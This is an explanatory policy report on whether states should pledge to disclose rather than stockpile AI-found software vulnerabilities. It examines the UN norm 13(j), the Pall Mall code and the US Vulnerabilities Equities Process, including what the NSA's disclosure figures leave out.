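# International commitments to disclose rather than stockpile software vulnerabilities found by AI

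## Why states keep or report software flaws

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. Governments often learn of flaws before the vendor, meaning whoever makes or maintains the software and can repair it. They can report a flaw so that the vendor fixes it, or keep it secret for intelligence, police or military use, which specialists call retention or stockpiling. AI systems have made this decision far more frequent. In tests, a single model from the AI company Anthropic found thousands of previously unknown flaws, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*.

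An AI-found flaw is one discovered mainly by an automated AI system, with or without human checking. A state that pledged to disclose such flaws would have to report each one to the vendor within an agreed time, including those its own agencies could have used against an adversary. As of early December 2026, no state appears to have made such a pledge in public. The nearest thing is a voluntary, non-binding norm that encourages responsible reporting of vulnerabilities. UN experts agreed on it in 2015, as one of eleven norms, and all member states later endorsed it. But as Benincasa (2026) points out in *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice*, it contains no deadlines and leaves open what states should do with flaws they want to keep. Even Interface's detailed guide to carrying out the norm, *Vulnerability Disclosure* (2024), lists a procedure for deciding what to do with flaws the government itself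 holds as an "enhanced" measure, not as one of its five baseline steps, which include naming a national coordinator and protecting researchers in law.

Diplomats have since discussed related proposals without settling the question. One was to add the vulnerability norm to a UN working group's list of confidence-building measures, which are steps that reduce mistrust and misreading between states without limiting their forces, such as a shared directory of officials to contact about an incident. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that the proposal lacked broad support when the group, which dealt with digital security, closed in July 2025, and that delegates dropped or deferred it. The permanent forum that replaced the group, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive meeting in July 2026. Speakers there said that AI automates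 the discovery of vulnerabilities, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. New Zealand nonetheless wanted the forum to limit its work on AI to building a shared understanding of what the technology means for cybersecurity, as the transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* shows. The forum's thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December, according to Global Partners Digital's calendar (2026).

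Outside the UN, Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, which concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI beneficial and away from bad actors. None of them commits a government to report the software flaws it holds.

### One flaw and its two possible ends

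Suppose four volunteers maintain a free library of code that decodes video. Phones, hospital equipment, home routers and the office computers of most governments contain it. A signals intelligence agency runs an AI system over the code, and the system flags a flaw that would let an outsider take control of a device. An analyst confirms that the flaw is real. The volunteers don't know about it, and no patch exists. Such a flaw is called a zero-day because the people who could fix it have had zero days to do so.

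In its review of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group uses "zero-day" more narrowly, counting only flaws that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was public. The mistake in the video library would not count until someone had exploited it and someone else had detected the exploitation. Published tallies like this are therefore a poor guide to what governments hold.

If the agency decides to report, it follows the steps of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which CEPA's *What's the Best Way to Defend Against AI Hacking* lists as finding the vulnerability, notifying the vendor, allowing time for a patch, and then publishing. The agency writes privately to the four volunteers with enough detail for them to reproduce the problem. They confirm it, write a patch and test that it breaks nothing else. They may also need to warn the companies that ship the library inside their own products.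 The order of these warnings matters because each extra person who knows before the patch is ready could leak the flaw. OpenAI's recent plan for handling AI-found flaws, which draws on work with the web programming language PHP, lets the maintainers decide who learns first, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*. Once the patch is out, the volunteers publish a notice and the flaw receives an entry in a public catalogue.

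Once a flaw is published, it becomes an N-day, a publicly known vulnerability with a patch that some users have not yet installed. Publication does not protect users until the patch is running on their devices. A phone may update overnight, while a hospital may wait months for the equipment maker to approve the change. In the meantime, attackers can read the same notice as defenders. The pressure on defenders can be severe. EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (2026) reports that flaws in PHP led some operators in Europe and elsewhere to take their sites offline in October 2026.

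If the agency keeps the flaw, the volunteers hear nothing. Its engineers write an exploit, meaning code or a method that uses the vulnerability. An operation also needs skilled operators, other tools, infrastructure and an organisation to direct them. With these in place, the agency might read a foreign ministry's correspondence for two years. States have used zero-days for more than spying. *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities* (Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson, 2017) cites their important role in Stuxnet, the malicious software that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme.

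The agency does not control how long this lasts. The volunteers may rewrite that part of the library for unrelated reasons and remove the mistake without noticing it. The foreign ministry may detect the intrusion and report what it finds. Or someone else may find the same flaw independently, which specialists call rediscovery. If a criminal group does so, hospitals in the agency's own country are open to attack through a flaw that the agency knew about and could have had fixed. Criminals now use AI to look for flaws. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that Google had learned that a criminal group held an AI-found flaw and planned to exploit it on a large scale. Google worked with the vendor to have it fixed before the group could do so. No government is known to have kept that flaw secret, but the case shows that a secret AI-found flaw can have more than one finder.

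An agency may also use a flaw for a period and report it afterwards. Charlet and her co-authors describe the American procedure as a choice between notifying the vendor and using the flaw temporarily. A pledge would then depend largely on how long the temporary use may last.

### Why the choice is hard

The choice is difficult mostly because a state and its rivals use the same software. If an intelligence agency reports a flaw, the volunteers who maintain the software can release a patch that reaches both the agency's own citizens and the foreign ministry it is spying on, and the agency loses its access. If the agency stays silent, it keeps that access but leaves both populations exposed. It can quietly protect some government networks, but not every bank and household, and each private warning makes the secret harder to keep.

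The defensive case for reporting a flaw is much stronger when the software runs a country's own power stations than when it runs mainly in a rival's. This helps explain why agencies that keep some flaws also report many others. Charlet and colleagues recount that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, reportedly disclosed more than 20 vulnerabilities to vendors in 2016, including flaws in the Firefox browser and Apple's operating systems. Healey and Daniel (2026) write in *After the Flood* that the US National Security Agency itself wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous.

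Some governments decide whether to disclose or retain a flaw through an equities process, an internal procedure in which agencies with different interests weigh the choice. The United States published the charter of its process in 2017. In response, Charlet and colleagues proposed that every state using zero-days openly acknowledge that it weighs security gains against the benefits of disclosure, bring civilian and commercial interests into the decision, and talk to outside experts. A state could do all of this and still retain every flaw it examined. A pledge to disclose goes much further because it settles the outcome in advance.

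A state that unilaterally reports every flaw it finds risks giving up its ways into rival networks while its rivals keep theirs. By early 2017, US intelligence officials were already telling Congress that more than 30 nations were adopting offensive cyber capabilities. A mutual pledge would address this risk if each side could check the other's compliance, but Benincasa argues that verification would require unprecedented access to national networks, to the point where monitoring would be hard to distinguish from espionage.

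AI affects whether states gain more from keeping a flaw or reporting it, though it is not yet clear by how much. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is already measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. If several AI systems can find the same flaw, it is likely to stay secret for less time, so a state gives up less by reporting it. However, AI could also give intelligence agencies a reason to keep the flaws they have. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a future in which faster discovery leaves governments with fewer exploits. An agency facing that scarcity has reason to guard those that remain.

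### Three ways a state comes to hold a flaw

In the video library example, the state's own agency discovers the flaw. This is the simplest case for a pledge, because the agency knows how it found the flaw, holds the technical details and can write to the vendor the same day. The promise "we will report what our AI systems find" has a clear meaning in this case, even if outsiders cannot check that the agency keeps it.

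States also buy flaws. Brokers purchase them from researchers, vet customers and resell them to state agencies or selected private clients, often on terms that depend on secrecy. A flaw loses most of its value once the software's vendor learns of it, so a government that reported every purchase would probably find sellers unwilling to deal with it. A police force can also pay a spyware company for access to a suspect's phone without learning which flaw made it possible, in which case it cannot report the flaw. Buyers may not know whether AI found a flaw either, since a researcher who used it has no particular reason to tell the broker. A pledge limited to flaws that a state's own agencies discover would not cover this trade, so an agency could buy from a contractor the kind of flaw it had promised not to keep. The Pall Mall Process, a non-binding initiative led by Britain and France, addresses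 the market in intrusion tools, and its code of practice for states refers to vulnerability management.

Companies and researchers report other flaws to governments, sometimes because the law requires it. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send public authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. In the United States, CPO Magazine's *New White House AI Platform to Foster Public-Private Coordination on Security Vulnerabilities* describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse proposed by the White House through which government and critical infrastructure companies would coordinate on AI-related security problems. Under the European law, the vendor already knows about the flaw, so a promise to tell the vendor would add nothing. The worry is that an intelligence service might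 see the report and use the flaw before the patch is ready. A pledge covering these flaws would instead need to promise that authorities who receive a report will not pass it to anyone who wants to exploit the flaw.

AI companies currently own some of the most capable systems for finding software flaws. When such a company finds a flaw, it decides whom to tell and when. A pledge among states would not bind the company, and would matter only when a government received the flaw from the company or used the company's model to find flaws itself.

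### What disclosure cannot stop

Even if every state reported every flaw, intrusions would continue, because many don't need a secret flaw. Benincasa lists social engineering, misconfiguration and supply chain compromise among the routes that would remain. Attackers using social engineering can, for example, trick employees into handing over their passwords and then log in with them. Misconfiguration lets attackers into databases that an administrator left open to the internet by mistake. In a supply chain compromise, attackers break into a supplier and reach its customers through a product those customers trust.

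N-days would also remain. Disclosure turns zero-days into N-days, so its benefit depends on how quickly users install patches. It also leads to repairs of many flaws that nobody would have attacked. Public catalogues list hundreds of thousands of vulnerabilities, and researchers have seen only a small fraction exploited. The number of flaws a state reports is therefore a weak measure of how much safer it has made anyone. Retention can still do harm, because the flaws an agency chooses to keep are presumably among the more useful ones.

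Some software has no vendor left to notify. Interface lists support for unmaintained code among the most advanced measures a government could take, which suggests that few governments provide it today. Other software has maintainers, but their time is limited. When Anthropic announced the results from its Mythos model, 99 percent of the zero-days it had found were still undefended, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At that scale, help deciding what to fix first may be worth more than further reports. The experts in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the US government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown but saw some use in it for this purpose. If a state sent a project's four volunteer maintainers a thousand unsorted AI findings in one week, it would have met the terms of its pledge, but most of the flaws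 would still be there a month later.

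## The 2015 UN norm on reporting vulnerabilities

A disclosure pledge would build on a one-sentence UN norm. In June 2015, government experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and Israel, agreed on a report that sets out eleven norms in paragraph 13. Norm 13(j) deals with vulnerabilities. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), states "should encourage responsible reporting of ICT [information and communications technology] vulnerabilities" and "share associated information on available remedies to such vulnerabilities" in order "to limit and possibly eliminate potential threats" to these technologies and to infrastructure that depends on them.

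### How the norm gained its standing

The experts' report was not binding, even on the 20 governments that had sent the experts, but it gained wider standing in the General Assembly later that year. According to the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2015), Russia introduced a draft resolution on behalf of 25 states, including the United States, China and North Korea, and the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and security, adopted it without a vote on 6 November. The full Assembly then adopted it as resolution 70/237, again without a vote, according to Kastelic's *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (2026). The resolution welcomes the report as a whole and calls on member states "to be guided" by it, but does not mention norm 13(j) separately.

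Some governments have since questioned how much that support is worth. Kastelic cites Cuba and Iran as states that considered the 2015 process too exclusive to reflect universal agreement, although Cuba had co-sponsored the resolution. Russia has argued that voluntary norms benefit only the states with more developed capabilities.

The experts offered the norms as recommendations for states to consider, and they accepted that developing countries might be unable to carry them out until they had the capacity. They also wrote that norms are not meant to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows, so a state that ignores norm 13(j) breaks no law. But they expected norms to let other countries assess a state's activities and intentions. A government that endorsed the report and then discouraged all reporting could still be criticized on terms it had accepted.

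### What each phrase asks, and of whom

The norm mainly calls on states to "encourage" reporting, which a state can do without reporting anything itself, for example by publishing an address for reports about government websites or by telling prosecutors not to prosecute honest researchers. Most of the people who would then send reports work outside government. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm J* lists security firms, independent researchers, manufacturers and standards bodies among those who help put the norm into practice. Because the norm is addressed to states, it affects these groups only through the laws and programmes that governments adopt.

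Other norms in the same list deal with the state's own conduct. Under norm 13(k), for instance, a state should not use its official emergency response teams, which handle serious cyber incidents, for malicious activity abroad. The drafters could have included a similar norm against states withholding vulnerabilities from vendors, but did not.

"Responsible reporting" is even less precise. Security specialists usually take it to mean something like coordinated disclosure, but the 2015 report does not define it, and the norm does not specify who should be told. A researcher who found the flaw in the free video library described earlier could write to the four volunteers, a national response team or a ministry, and could plausibly call any of these responsible reporting. The volunteers can start a repair only if the information reaches them.

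The second verb, "share", applies to the state itself, but it covers only information on available remedies. A remedy might be a patch or a temporary measure, such as switching off the affected feature. While the flaw in the video library is still a zero-day, there is no patch and quite possibly no temporary measure, so the agency that holds it has little or nothing to share. After the volunteers release a patch, governments following the norm would spread the news. The norm's most direct call for state action therefore applies mainly to N-days.

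The same report goes further in its list of confidence-building measures. It proposes that states voluntarily exchange information on vulnerabilities in products, and that national response teams tell one another about vulnerabilities and attack patterns. These proposals cover the flaws as well as the remedies, and the second identifies response teams as a channel for sharing this information. However, each state can still choose which flaws to mention, so an agency could leave out any it wanted to keep.

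### What the experts added in 2021

A later expert group wrote guidance on each of the eleven norms. Its 2021 report, which the General Assembly also welcomed, has five paragraphs on norm 13(j). The group first described the norm as a reminder to states that flaws need attention quickly, so that malicious actors have less chance to exploit them. It also connected "timely discovery" and responsible disclosure with trust between states, an early version of the argument that disclosure can build confidence.

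Much of the guidance concerns disclosure policies, which tell a finder where to send a report, what will happen to it and how long to wait before publishing. The experts thought that such policies, together with international cooperation, would make disclosure routine and consistent. They mentioned coordinated vulnerability disclosure by name, which the 2015 text had not, and suggested that states develop guidance and incentives with industry. The states' guidance could cover the roles of everyone involved, the technical details to publish and the protection of sensitive data. All of this should be consistent with domestic legislation, which leaves room for laws that send reports somewhere other than the vendor.

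The experts also suggested that states consider legal protection for researchers and for penetration testers, who attack systems to find their weak points. This protection matters because many laws against hacking prohibit entering a system without permission, whatever the motive. A researcher who examines a copy of the video library at home runs little risk, but one who confirms the same flaw on a hospital's live equipment could face prosecution and may decide not to report it. The guidance does not specify which acts deserve protection, or whether protection should extend to researchers who test systems in another country.

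In 2021 the experts also suggested that states could consider "impartial legal frameworks, policies and programmes" to guide decisions on handling vulnerabilities and to curb the commercial trade in them. This comes close to describing an equities process for flaws that governments hold, but the experts did not use that term or make clear whether the decisions included those of intelligence agencies. The wording is also weaker than in the 2015 norm, which says that states "should" encourage reporting. Most of the 2021 additions describe things that states "could consider" or "can" do.

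Under the neighbouring norm 13(i), on supply chains and the spread of malicious tools, the experts made the more demanding suggestion that states consider national measures to prohibit the exploitation of vulnerabilities that may compromise systems and networks. Read literally, this would cover a state's own hackers, since it has no exception for intelligence work. Governments with large signals intelligence agencies probably did not understand it that way. The passage is about stopping the spread of malicious tools, and each state would design its own domestic measures.

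### Vulnerabilities and AI in the later UN talks

From 2021 to 2025, all UN members could discuss the norms in the working group on digital security, but reporting vulnerabilities was not a prominent subject. Kastelic counts more than 800 interventions on rules, norms and principles and sorts the main ones into seven themes, including critical infrastructure, human rights and how to attribute attacks. Norm 13(j), on reporting vulnerabilities, has no theme of its own. The closest is the theme on supply chains and the market in intrusion tools, which delegates mostly discussed under norm 13(i).

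In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states expressed concern about the exploitation of flaws in products and about the growing market for vulnerabilities. They added that intrusion capabilities could be used in ways consistent with international law, and that measures against the market should not stop states, particularly developing countries, from obtaining tools for lawful purposes. States reaffirmed all eleven norms, but norm 13(j) is not among the five that the report restates in detail. They did not finish a voluntary checklist of practical steps for carrying out the norms, and passed it to the permanent Global Mechanism for further work.

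The 2025 report's paragraph on emerging technologies includes AI. States noted that such technologies can create both vulnerabilities and security solutions, and that large language models had lowered the barriers to malicious activity, citing AI-generated malware and deepfakes as examples. They also wanted AI systems and their training data to be secure. The paragraph does not mention AI systems that search other software for flaws. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reports that the EU and several developing countries wanted to give AI threats priority, while the United States and Israel opposed treating them in depth.

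Individual states also proposed new norms, but none won consensus. South Africa wanted one against AI-powered cyber operations and attacks on AI systems. Bangladesh asked states to ensure that AI built into digital systems was transparent, accountable and unbiased. El Salvador sought better protection for people who enter systems in good faith to deal with vulnerabilities. China proposed that companies commit to telling partners and users about serious flaws in their products in good time and offering remedies. China's text comes closest to a disclosure duty, but it covers vendors that already know about a flaw. Kastelic's non-exhaustive list of these proposals includes none for governments to disclose the flaws they hold.

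The Global Mechanism has inherited the eleven norms and the task of discussing how to carry them out and whether to add more. Remarks at its July 2026 meeting made the connection to automated discovery that was missing from the 2025 paragraph, but they did not change the norm or the guidance on it. Regional bodies have been trying to put the norms into practice. Interface's *How the EU implements the UN cyber norms* mentions a checklist from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, an EU paper for the July meeting and guidelines that the African Union is preparing, but it describes progress among states as uneven.

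### What the norm leaves out

Benincasa's two objections, that the norm sets no deadline and does not address retention, still hold after the 2021 guidance. The words "quickly" and "timely" show that the experts wanted speed, but they don't set a number of days or specify when the reporting period starts. In the video library case, it could start when the AI system flags the flaw, when the analyst confirms it or when the agency finishes deciding what to do with it. If the agency is allowed to take two years to decide, a deadline of a few days after the decision would achieve very little.

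The lack of a named recipient causes more trouble as software becomes more layered. A company that builds the video library into a hospital scanner is also a vendor, and it may be the only one able to update the machine. *Operationalizing international cybersecurity norms*, by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, describes a UNIDIR event on the norm where participants discussed how hard it can be to identify everyone who should take part in a disclosure. They observed that car manufacturers, for instance, may now count as vendors. Benincasa adds that the norm does not settle which responsibilities fall to states and which to private actors. A government could report a flaw to the volunteers and consider its work done, even if the scanner maker never hears about it.

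The norm has no rule for vulnerabilities that a state itself holds. It does not distinguish between those an agency discovers, those it buys and those a company reports to it. It also does not call for governments to disclose whether they keep any.

Finally, neither the norm nor the 2021 guidance mentions automated discovery or the volume of reports, a gap that AI has made important. To "encourage" reporting makes sense if finders are few and may stay silent for fear of prosecution or lack of reward, which was a reasonable view of the problem in 2015. But an AI system needs no encouragement, and the shortage is then of maintainers' time. A state could meet the norm by encouraging many unverified reports, since the norm does not require it to confirm that a flaw is real, put the most dangerous flaws first or help write a patch.

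The guidance on legal protection was also written with people in mind. It covers "researchers and penetration testers", and a court could probably treat someone who directs an AI system at software as a researcher. The case is harder if the system works largely on its own and enters a live network that its operator never meant it to test. The norm still covers flaws found by AI, since it applies to vulnerabilities however someone finds them, but it gives governments little guidance on handling them.

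### Whether keeping a flaw breaks the norm

Suppose the state whose agency holds the video library flaw publishes a disclosure policy, protects researchers from prosecution and promptly passes on news of patches. But the agency keeps the flaw secret for two years and uses it to read a foreign ministry's correspondence. Has the state gone against norm 13(j)?

A government lawyer could make a fairly strong case that the state has not broken the norm. It has encouraged reporting and shared the available remedies, which is all that the norm's wording requires. The experts made clear that norms do not restrict lawful conduct, and Benincasa notes that no dedicated international legal framework governs cyber capabilities. Later guidance on how to decide what to do with a vulnerability would have little purpose if states always had to report it, and in 2025 all states accepted that intrusion capabilities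 can have lawful uses. It is also hard to believe that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and Israel agreed in 2015 to give up a valuable source of intelligence through a sentence that does not mention it.

This defence covers keeping the flaw, but not every use of it. Whatever norm 13(j) permits, using the flaw to damage a power grid in breach of international law would go against norm 13(f), which protects critical infrastructure.

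A critic would point to the norm's stated purpose, which is to limit and possibly eliminate potential threats. An unpatched flaw in phones and hospital equipment is clearly such a threat, and every month of secrecy prolongs it. A state that urges private researchers to report what they find, while its own agency keeps what it finds secret, is working against the purpose it asks others to serve. The 2021 guidance that flaws should be dealt with quickly strengthens this argument. Norm 13(g), under which states should protect their own critical infrastructure, strengthens it further, because the agency has knowingly left hospitals at home exposed.

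The critic explains the norm's purpose better, but a purpose clause cannot easily create a duty that the rest of the sentence lacks. Even the purpose is hedged, since "limit" allows some threats to remain. The technology companies in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord would gain from receiving more reports, so they have every reason to read the norm strictly. They say that stockpiling weakens cooperation between governments and industry and puts public trust at risk. Yet they support an equities process that starts from a presumption of disclosure, covers every flaw the government holds, operates as openly as possible and includes economic, consumer and diplomatic interests. A presumption can be overcome, so even on this reading an agency may sometimes keep a flaw secret.

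On the more defensible reading, norm 13(j) permits a state to keep a particular flaw for a reason it has weighed, but keeping flaws by default, without weighing the reasons, is hard to reconcile with the norm's purpose. Supporters of a pledge to disclose every AI-found flaw could therefore appeal to that purpose, but they could not fairly claim that states had already agreed to such a pledge. Any government is still free to adopt the stricter reading for itself, as Benincasa points out about the UN norms in general.

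### What the Pall Mall code adds

The Pall Mall Process, the British and French initiative on the market in intrusion tools, produced a text in April 2025 that touches on the flaws governments hold. That text, the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), recalls norm 13(j) but says states should encourage "coordinated" instead of "responsible" reporting. This small change is useful because "coordinated" suggests an exchange between the finder and the vendor, whereas "responsible" mostly describes the finder's good behaviour.

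The code's important provision comes near the end, among practices meant to make governments' dealings with the market more transparent. It asks supporters to define "an evaluation process for decisions surrounding discovered cybersecurity vulnerabilities". This describes an equities process without using the term, and it is more direct than the 2021 guidance because the code is about how governments themselves buy and use intrusion capabilities. The code also asks states to encourage companies to publish their own disclosure procedures. Other practices apply when a government retains a vulnerability and may go on to use it. Supporters should record how officials authorise the use of intrusion tools, and have a court or other independent authority review it.

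The code leaves the design of the evaluation to each government. It contains no presumption in favour of disclosure, no list of agencies that should take part, and no deadline for reviewing retained flaws. Although the provision appears under the heading of transparency, it does not call for governments to publish the process or report how many flaws they keep. Even though the code concerns purchases, the word "discovered" could be read to exclude flaws that a state buys, or those hidden inside a tool that it rents from a spyware company.

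According to the code, AI can improve defence but is expected to make intrusion tools more widely available and harder to monitor and regulate. The code does not address what this means for the evaluation process, such as whether an AI-found flaw should get a quicker decision because others may soon find it.

Some states and international organisations support the code, but it lacks the universal endorsement of the UN norms. Its supporters describe it as voluntary and non-binding. They write that they "will commit" to its aims, but many of the practices apply only "where appropriate" or "to the extent possible", and all are subject to national law. A companion code for industry, which Benincasa expects to address how vulnerabilities are handled, would extend the process to the companies that find and sell flaws.

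## The US equities process and the intelligence case for keeping flaws

US officials wrote the first charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in 2010, fifteen years before the Pall Mall code recommended this kind of evaluation process. They kept even its existence secret for four years. The process now favours disclosure on paper, but it is harder to establish how far it does so in practice because the government publishes very little about the flaws it keeps.

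### From a secret policy to a public charter

Zetter reports in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that agencies that should have followed the process between 2010 and 2013 did not. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, told Zetter that only the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, was reviewing the flaws it found. The NSA did this internally, and its decisions did not reach the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy across the government.

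Pressure to change this grew after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance. In 2013 a presidential review group recommended that the government generally ensure that zero-days are "quickly blocked", as Schneier recalls in *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA*.

In April 2014, security researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw that had been present since 2012 in OpenSSL, a free library that websites use to encrypt their traffic. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and had kept it secret to collect intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, replied that the agencies had learned of Heartbleed only when the public did. To support the denial, ODNI disclosed that the government had a formal process for deciding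 whether to report flaws, and that the process favoured reporting them. The National Security Council also backed disclosure, except where there was a clear national security or law enforcement need, according to *NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities* (2014). Outsiders could not check the denial, but the government had now publicly committed to disclosing flaws by default.

Later that month Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*, explained the policy on the White House website. He accepted that a huge stockpile of undisclosed flaws would leave Americans unprotected, but he did not think this meant the government should give up keeping flaws altogether. He also wrote that the White House had "re-invigorated" the process that spring.

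The new arrangement also changed who took part. An older memo, which the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) obtained through a lawsuit in 2015, made the NSA's defensive arm the secretariat and let the Department of Homeland Security join only case by case. *NSA says how often, not when, it discloses software flaws* (Menn, 2015) reports that Homeland Security had a regular seat under the new arrangement, and that a former official described it as often the most vigorous "dove" in the discussions.

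Officials had blacked out much of the memo before releasing it. In 2016, former White House officials argued that the government was losing public trust by refusing to explain the process, according to The Intercept's *Ex-White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools*. The White House released a new charter on 15 November 2017 (Sauter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter*, 2017).

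### How a flaw moves through the process

Suppose the agency that found the flaw in the video library is American. To meet the charter's threshold for submission, a flaw must be newly discovered and not publicly known, so the video flaw qualifies and an N-day would not. It doesn't matter whether an analyst or an AI system found the flaw. The process also covers flaws that contractors discover while working for the government and some that foreign governments share.

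The agency sends a description of the flaw to the secretariat, along with a recommendation to disclose or withhold it. The secretariat has one business day to alert the other agencies, which have five days to say how either choice would affect their offensive or defensive work. A review board then decides. Its members include the CIA, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State, according to Zetter. The agency that found the flaw can call experts to support its recommendation. If the members cannot agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council, which oversees the process.

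The four volunteers, and the hospitals and phone owners who use their code, are represented on the board only through government departments. Civil liberties groups objected to this when they first saw the earlier charter, but the board is still made up of officials.

The charter sorts the considerations into four groups: the defensive risk, the flaw's value for intelligence, police and military operations, the effect on companies, and the effect on relations with other countries. The public's interest and the security of critical systems take priority unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The nine questions that Daniel published in 2014 give a better idea of how officials weigh these considerations. He asked how widely important systems depended on the vulnerable product, how risky it was to leave it unpatched, how much harm an adversary or criminal group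 could do, how likely someone else was to find the flaw, and whether the government would notice if someone else was using it. To judge the case for keeping the flaw, he asked how badly the government needed the intelligence, whether it could get it some other way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly and then report it. His last question was whether anyone could patch or otherwise contain the flaw.

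For the video library, the answers to the defensive questions strongly favor disclosure, because the code is so widespread and a patch is feasible. But if the foreign ministry's correspondence is valuable and there is no other way to get it, the answers to the intelligence questions strongly favor keeping the flaw, and the charter has no formula for weighing the two. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that a reliable formula exists. She told Zetter that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk of many flaws, because it may know how many direct customers run a piece of code but not how many other manufacturers have built it into medical devices or banking machines. The board would have the same trouble with the video library, because its volunteers have no customer list.

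If the board decides to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to do it. Under the stated time limits, an uncontested flaw could reach the vendor in less than three weeks, a much firmer timetable than anything in norm 13(j). The board can also choose an option between disclosing the flaw and keeping it secret. It can warn only selected organisations, limit how agencies may use the flaw, or let the vendor know by "indirect means", a phrase the government has not explained.

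If the board decides to retain the flaw, it reviews the decision each year until it chooses disclosure, the flaw becomes public, or an update removes it. There is no maximum retention period. If an agency learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw, it must tell the secretariat, and the members then have one business day to decide whether to disclose. That safeguard works only if the government notices the exploitation, which a capable adversary would try to hide.

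### What escapes review

An agency need not submit a flaw to the board if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. It must still tell the board's chair about each flaw it excludes, and all the members learn how many flaws each agency has excluded.

The exemption for sellers is the more troubling of the two. Zetter explains that a seller needs a non-disclosure agreement when the sale is not exclusive and it wants to offer the same flaw to other customers. Several buyers may already hold such a flaw, which makes it a poor choice to keep secret for long. Under the charter's own criteria, the board should review these flaws with particular care. A former White House official told Menn that the NSA's disclosure figures include purchased flaws, so at least some are reviewed, but nobody outside the government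 knows how many are not.

The process is also a policy, and only the duty to report on it to Congress is set by law. Any administration can rewrite it if it notifies the congressional intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher and former government cybersecurity strategist, told Zetter he could easily imagine a reversal in which agencies kept flaws by default and disclosed them only for a reason. Healey and Daniel have since argued that the process needs to change because of AI-driven discovery.

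### What 91 percent and 39 disclosures leave out

The best-known figure about American disclosure comes from NSA's *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise* (2015), which says the agency had "historically" released more than 91 percent of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. Vendors had fixed some of the other 9 percent before the agency told them, and the agency had withheld the rest for national security reasons. A week later, the NSA's director, Michael Rogers, gave about 91 percent as the figure for the previous year, according to Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015). The long-run average and the single-year rate may match, but they are different measurements, and the agency published no counts for either.

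The 91 percent disclosure rate cannot show how many flaws the agency kept without the number it reviewed. Schneier notes in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that the remaining 9 percent could be one flaw, ten or a thousand. The rate also describes the flaws an agency reviews each year, not the total it holds. If an agency reviewed 100 flaws a year and kept nine, and each stayed useful for seven years, it would eventually hold 63 at a time while still reporting 91 percent. Seven years is plausible, since a study by the research organisation RAND found that one set of flaws generally lasted at least that long. An agency that used AI to find 5,000 flaws a year could keep 450 a year at the same disclosure rate.

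Severity matters just as much. An agency that disclosed 91 minor flaws in obscure products and kept nine serious ones in phone operating systems would have the same disclosure rate as an agency that disclosed 91 serious flaws and kept nine minor ones, but the second would have done far more for public safety. There is reason to suspect that the first case is closer to reality, because Benincasa observes that the vulnerabilities with the greatest potential impact have often been the least likely to be reported.

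It is also unclear which flaws the figure covers. A flaw counted only if it entered the internal review, and EFF pointed out that the NSA had not given the criteria for entry. An agency that reviewed only the flaws it was already leaning towards reporting would have a very high disclosure rate. Current and former officials also told Menn that the NSA often used flaws in its own operations before reporting them. If the agency used the video library flaw to read the foreign ministry's mail for two years and then told the volunteers about it, that flaw would count among the 91 percent. A serving official said the share of serious flaws disclosed had not changed significantly after the White House took control. The NSA may already have been disclosing nearly every flaw it could spare, or the new process may have had little effect on it.

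The other figure is more recent and covers the whole process. ODNI's single-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that 39 vulnerabilities were disclosed to vendors or the public in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were reconsiderations from earlier years. So the board sometimes changes its mind, and about a quarter of the year's disclosures were of flaws the government had previously chosen to keep. How long it had kept them and why it disclosed them are unknown. If it did so because criminals or rivals had begun using the same flaws, that would be useful evidence about how often others find the flaws the government keeps.

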